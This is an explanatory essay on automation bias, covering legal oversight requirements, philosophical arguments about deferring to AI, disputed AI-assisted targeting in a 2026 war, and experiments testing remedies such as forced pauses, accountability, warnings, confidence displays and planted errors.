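Of the five conditions, Article 14 deals mainly with competence and the power to override. It does not specify how long a person must have to decide, whether they need information from elsewhere, or what should happen if their employer discourages disagreement. It requires developers to make oversight possible, but does not itself require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors. A system could therefore give its users every tool Article 14 lists, and they could still accept all of its mistakes.

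### Whether deference wrongs the person who defers

These laws aim to protect the people a decision affects. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that deference can also damage the agency of the person who defers. They distinguish weak automation bias, in which someone follows an aid without looking at contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which someone follows it despite having looked at that evidence. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence, but their main argument is about the strong form. They accept that deference can be rational when a system is reliably better than people at a task that people can't check.

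Jovchevski and colleagues begin with the idea that people act autonomously only if their actions fit their own beliefs. In their example, an AI system classifies a growth in a patient's lung as benign. The growth has irregular, spiky edges and the patient smoked heavily, so the radiologist thinks it is probably not benign. The radiologist still sends the patient home because the system seems more authoritative. The authors say that this action conflicts with the radiologist's own belief.

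This argument works only if the radiologist still thinks the growth is dangerous after taking the system's answer into account. Someone might reason, "It looks dangerous to me, but the system is right more often than I am, so it is probably benign." That may be a medical mistake, but the reasoning is consistent. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that the argument does not cover people who are unsure of themselves, who may be most of those who defer. A radiologist who remains convinced of the danger and still discharges the patient seems more likely to fear the consequences of disagreeing than to trust the system too much.

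To cover people who are unsure, they argue that autonomy also requires the ability to revise one's beliefs. A person can reasonably keep trusting a good system after one error, but someone who keeps trusting it as errors accumulate may have lost that ability. This is reasonable, but it assumes that people find out about the errors. A radiologist may never hear what happened to a patient who went home, and an officer does not learn about the wanted man whom the glasses missed, so their trust may stay the same because they have seen no reason to change it.

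A third argument is that people who see contrary evidence and still defer may lose self-respect, no longer regarding themselves as entitled to decide. Jovchevski and colleagues blame this partly on workplaces that treat the system's answer as the default and make staff justify any departure from it. Over time, people may lose both the skill and the confidence to disagree. A job could plausibly change someone in this way, but deference alone is weak evidence that it has. A family doctor who accepts a heart specialist's opinion doesn't lose standing as a doctor, because knowing when to defer is part of the job. The argument also fits awkwardly with what Jovchevski and colleagues say about the Canadian judges, whose deference they attribute to institutional pressure rather than to automation bias. If institutions are the main cause, the complaint is about how employers treat staff.

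Jovchevski and colleagues' final argument concerns a duty to other people. They draw on the debate about autonomous weapons, in which some philosophers hold that a person must make any decision to kill because a machine can't appreciate the value of a human life. A person who approves a strike only because the system is usually right has given a reason to trust the system, but not a reason why this particular strike is justified. They suggest that an error made this way is morally worse than the same error by a fully autonomous weapon, because the person was there to exercise judgement.

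The duty is easier to defend when a recommendation contains a hidden value judgement than when it concerns a matter of fact. Doctors rely on blood tests without being able to explain the chemistry, and few patients would feel wronged by that. If a system is better at telling whether a growth is malignant, "it is usually right" may be a good enough reason to believe it. But whether a military target is worth the likely civilian deaths is partly a question of values, and a system's record of accurate identification does not settle it. The comparison with autonomous weapons is less convincing, because the victims die in either case. The human approval may still do additional harm by making it look as though someone had weighed their lives.

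### Target selection in the Iran war

The US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026 is a disputed test of these ideas. US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence data and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that it gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Before the war, they write, a US unit of 20 people using Maven had matched a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq War that needed more than 2,000 support staff. A smaller team is faster, but it has fewer people who might know that a building's use has changed.

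Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds, but it does not show how long anyone had to decide. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes per target, and planners may have examined some targets months earlier.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. In June, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision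 but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Both companies have an interest in clearing the software, and officials may have an interest in blaming it.

Human approval would establish who had formal authority over the strike, but each explanation for the strike points to a different failure of effective control. If the intelligence was outdated, the person approving the strike may have had no independent information because they checked the target against the same records the software used. If someone ignored warnings, the people who had the information could not change the outcome. If people relied too much on the software, they may have had both the information and the time to stop the strike but used neither. More than one of these explanations could be true.

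A similar dispute concerns Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza to list suspected fighters. Jovchevski and colleagues cite reports that analysts sometimes approved its suggestions within seconds. They argue that if analysts had so little time, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system rather than from automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such brief checks were probably incorrect, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required before a strike. On either account, the analyst who approved a name may have had little effect on the outcome, because a commander had already decided how quickly analysts should work or how much doubt to accept.

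## Measures against undue deference and how well they work

People may defer to an aid because checking takes effort, because they trust it too much or because they have never seen it fail. Each cause suggests a different remedy, and researchers have tested several. Most of the tests used students or online volunteers. Some counted only how often people followed wrong advice, so a remedy could score well even if it made people ignore good advice too.

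### Less reliance or better judgement

The doctor in the earlier example gets 80 of 100 cases right when working alone. With an aid that is right in 90 cases, the doctor gets 90 right. Suppose the hospital tries two measures. One makes the doctor 40% less likely to follow advice that contradicts the doctor's own answer, whether that advice is right or wrong. The other helps the doctor recognise wrong advice and changes nothing else.

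| | Errors corrected (of 18) | Right answers lost (of 8) | Accuracy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 15 | 5 | 90 | 63% | 17% |
| Doctor follows less advice of every kind | 9 | 3 | 86 | 38% | 50% |
| Doctor recognises more wrong advice | 15 | 3 | 92 | 38% | 17% |

Both measures reduce over-reliance equally, so a study that included only wrong advice would not show the difference between them. But the measure that makes people follow less advice of every kind lowers accuracy by four points, while the other raises it by two. The first prevents two errors but allows six others, so it is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents are more than three times as harmful as those it allows.

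### Deciding before seeing the advice

A forced pause is meant to stop people from accepting advice without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several kinds of pause with 199 online volunteers. The volunteers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some rounds, the volunteers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they had to answer first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

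The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient. The figures for right suggestions are calculated from the other two columns.

| | AI wrong | AI right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation immediately | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Forced pause | 27% | 67% | 57% |

Volunteers followed 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions when they were forced to pause, compared with 64% when they weren't. They also seem to have made less use of its right suggestions, but this drop was much smaller, so the pauses probably helped them somewhat to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. If it had been wrong only 10% of the time and the volunteers had behaved the same way, the pauses would have lowered accuracy by two or three percentage points. This estimate is rough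 because it depends on a small difference between overall scores.

Forced pauses may help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, volunteers who enjoy effortful thinking correctly chose both the ingredient to replace and its replacement 11% of the time with a pause and 2% without. For the other volunteers, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to replace, so the evidence that pauses help one group more is weak.

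It is uncertain whether these results apply to professionals. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment diagnosed no better when they answered before seeing the AI's estimate. Answering first also takes time in every case, including the many in which the aid is right. The main advantage of answering first is that when the aid flags nothing, the person has already searched for problems. A pause that begins only when advice appears can't prevent omission errors, because the aid gives no advice when it misses a problem.

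### Holding people accountable

Holding people accountable is meant to give them a reason to check a decision aid's advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who had not been made accountable.

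Accountability has had less effect on professionals. In a 1998 experiment by Mosier's group, making airline pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so being held accountable by an experimenter may add little. An earlier report, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), found that people who felt accountable checked the automation more, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

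Liu and Wu (2026) tested accountability with 96 licensed doctors in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases. After each diagnosis, the doctor saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise the diagnosis if it differed from the AI's. The table shows how the final diagnoses varied with what the doctors read about responsibility.

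| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No special instructions | 59.2% |
| The doctor bears full responsibility | 59.6% |
| Doctor and AI developer share it equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders when doctor and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference, and the lower score with shared responsibility could be due to chance. The reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points (plausible range 4 to 21), one of the few promising results with professionals. But doctors who received the reminders also changed their diagnoses more often than those without special instructions, so they may have improved mainly by accepting more good advice rather than by resisting bad advice. Liu and Wu do not report results for right and wrong advice separately.

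A reminder that appears when the doctor and the AI disagree can't help when both make the same mistake. Liu and Wu acknowledge that doctors might come to ignore the reminders. Holding people accountable can increase deference if following the aid is the easiest choice to defend, as the survey of Canadian judges and lawyers suggests.

### Training and warnings

Training and warnings are meant to correct excessive trust before people start using an aid. Skitka gave 144 students one of three kinds of training before a simulated flight. One group learned that they could check the aid's directions against the instruments, and a second learned that they had to. The third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

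The students followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong directions after the ordinary training, 3.31 after the order to check and 2.59 after learning about the errors. Only the last group did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to every direction had no effect. None of the measures reduced omission errors, perhaps because continuously watching every instrument is harder than checking one direction.

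Some of the students worked in pairs, but a second person did not reduce either kind of error. This is a reason for caution about the EU rule that two people must separately confirm some face recognition matches. The evidence is weak, though, because the paired students shared a screen and one of them had arithmetic problems to solve.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students classified invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI was wrong on ten of the 60 samples, all with the same mix of cells. Students given no information about its accuracy misclassified 29% of those ten, compared with 20% for students who read that 80% of its recommendations were correct and 13% for those who read that 20% were wrong. Only the difference between 29% and 13% was statistically clear, and only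 in the second half of the aided task.

The students with no information estimated the AI's error rate most accurately (22%, against a true rate of 17%) but followed its errors most often. Evidently, people can know how often an aid fails and still not recognise individual failures.

In a second experiment, with 198 online volunteers, a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors from about 30% to 17% on samples for which the AI gave wrong advice. After the researchers switched the AI off, volunteers who had received no warning still misclassified about 28% of samples of that kind, as if they had learned the AI's mistake, compared with about 14% for those who had been warned. In a third experiment, people who were warned still made more errors than people who had never used the AI.

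The warnings hardly affected accuracy when the advice was right, but the task was so easy that people who ignored the AI completely would have done almost as well. The experiments therefore can't show whether a warning helps people tell good advice from bad or just makes them ignore more of it. Longer training doesn't always prevent undue deference either, since the doctors in Pakistan followed some planted errors after 20 hours of it.

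### Showing the aid's confidence

Showing people an aid's confidence in each case gives them some indication of when it may fail, which a general warning that it sometimes fails does not. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that automation bias tends to be stronger when people don't get this information.

The trial that raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points showed them both how accurate the language model was in general and a colour indicating its confidence in each case, according to its registry entry, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The trial can't establish which of the two helped, or whether both were necessary.

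Confidence ratings take little time to read, but they are useful only if the aid is wrong more often when its confidence is low. Suppose an aid is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and marks 20 as doubtful. If eight of its errors are among those 20, a doctor who checks only those cases will examine most of the errors. If the ratings are unrelated to accuracy, the 20 doubtful cases will contain about two errors, and the doctor will have less reason to look for the other eight.

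Even a good confidence rating helps only if the person can do better than the aid in the cases rated doubtful. In Agarwal's experiment, radiologists saw the AI's estimated probabilities and became less accurate when its predictions were uncertain.

### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help people judge whether advice makes sense, but they may also make the advice more persuasive. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested both possibilities with 200 online volunteers, who judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The volunteers could change their answers after seeing an AI's estimate, which was wrong half the time by design. About half the volunteers also saw how the car's features had influenced the estimate.

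On average, each volunteer changed a right answer to a wrong one about once and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. The correlations Matschak and colleagues report imply that explanations added about 0.3 harmful changes per person and less than 0.1 helpful ones, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

The paper's claim that explanations can increase harmful reliance therefore depends mainly on a questionnaire. Volunteers who found the AI more transparent tended to trust it more and consider it more responsible for the outcome, and volunteers with those beliefs made more harmful changes. However, they answered after the task, so some may have called the AI competent because they had already followed it. Those who found it more transparent also made more helpful changes, to about the same degree, which suggests that they relied on the AI more in general rather than being worse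 at telling good advice from bad.

Other evidence gives little reason to expect explanations to help much. Vicente and Matute note that the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on the performance of people working with AI. Explanations had no detectable effect on Dutch police officers' trust, but they helped people answer law school test questions when the page contained everything needed to check them. Romeo and Conti recommend designing explanations that prompt people to verify the advice independently.

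Results from lay volunteers may also not hold for professionals. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of skin diagnosis, published in August 2026, whose title refers to "divergent impacts" of explanations on clinicians and lay people. A dermatologist can check an explanation against what they know about skin disease, while a patient may be able to judge only whether it sounds convincing.

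### Planted errors and regular work without the aid

Planted errors give people a reason to keep checking an aid that almost never fails. Some airport X-ray systems similarly insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags and notify the screener afterwards.

Suppose a radiologist reads 10,000 scans a year with an aid that is wrong on ten of them. If the hospital plants 100 more errors and the radiologist catches 70, it can estimate that the radiologist would catch about 70% of similar real errors. The hospital could measure omission and commission errors separately by hiding some of the aid's correct marks and adding some false ones.

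The 1993 flight simulation provides indirect support for planting errors, since people noticed more of the malfunctions that the system missed when its reliability varied. But planted errors could also reduce all reliance on the aid. In this example, they raise the error rate that the radiologist sees from 0.1% to 1.1%, which could make the aid seem much worse than it is. The radiologist might also learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at catching real ones. The hospital would have to correct every planted error before it affected a patient.

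Regular work without the aid is meant to preserve the skills people need to judge its advice. Aviation Today argued in 2000 that pilots who sometimes turn off the computer to practise are probably better at monitoring it the rest of the time. This is plausible, but the magazine offered it as common sense rather than an experimental result.

Colonoscopy studies give mixed evidence on whether regular unaided work preserves doctors' skill. After the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors still did 47% of examinations without it, but their unaided detection rate fell. The three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which half of the rooms had AI, found no sign of a lasting loss. Either regular unaided work is not always enough or something else caused the fall at the Polish centres.

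Working without a useful aid also worsens results. If AI raises the share of patients in whom doctors find an adenoma by eight percentage points, switching it off for one examination in ten would mean that doctors find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 1,000. Practice on recorded examinations would avoid this loss but would not exercise the skill of moving the camera.

### Questioning the user's reasons

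A reflection machine prompts users to examine their reasons for a decision. For example, before a radiologist accepts that a growth is benign, it might prompt them to explain the growth's irregular edge. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend such machines, along with "defeaters", a philosophical term for considerations that undermine a reason to believe something. Both create what the researchers call "epistemic friction", which makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. The researchers base their recommendation on philosophical argument, not experiments.

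The closest experimental evidence is mixed. Reminders about responsibility seemed to help doctors who disagreed with the AI, but the word "Verify" did not help students flying a simulated aircraft. A question about a particular growth may work better than a general prompt because it prompts the radiologist to look at the scan, though the radiologist could answer by repeating the aid's explanation.

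It also matters which users are questioned. Questioning only people who accept advice makes acceptance more laborious, so it may reduce reliance on good and bad advice alike, while questioning only those who reject it penalises disagreement. Questioning everyone avoids both problems but takes time. At 20 seconds a case, a doctor with 100 cases would spend 33 minutes answering. Asking only about cases that the aid marks as doubtful would save time but miss the aid's high-confidence errors.

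### When there is no time to pause

None of the experiments with these measures used a live overlay, so their value in surgery or on patrol is partly a matter of judgement. A forced pause is most practical when the work already contains one. In gallbladder surgery, the surgeon must obtain the critical view of safety before cutting anything. The software could keep the overlay off until the surgeon has identified the ducts, then show its own outline. If the outline didn't match the surgeon's identification, the surgeon could look again while the patient was stable.

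The same delay would be a mistake during bleeding, when a one-second pause would cancel out the time saved by Zhang and colleagues' boxes. An overlay that surgeons call up on demand avoids a compulsory delay, but most people who used one in Marcus and colleagues' experiment still missed the surgical clip.

Software could show its confidence without making the surgeon pause, for example by drawing an uncertain outline with a dashed line. However, extra graphics can themselves hold attention, and the live threat estimate did not make soldiers more accurate overall. Planting errors is too dangerous in a real operation, but trainers could do it in a simulator, where surgeons could also practise without the overlay.

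An officer whose glasses show a face recognition alert can often compare the man's face with the watchlist photograph before approaching him. The main risk of waiting is that he may disappear into the crowd. If the glasses mark him as armed, however, the officer could be killed while checking or could kill an innocent man by acting at once. Police forces therefore have to prepare for this situation in advance, for example with exercises that include false alerts and a rule that an alert alone never justifies force.

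That rule would reduce reliance on correct and false alerts equally, which is usually a drawback. It is easier to justify when threats are so rare that most alerts are false, and the officer could still act on other evidence, such as a visible gun.
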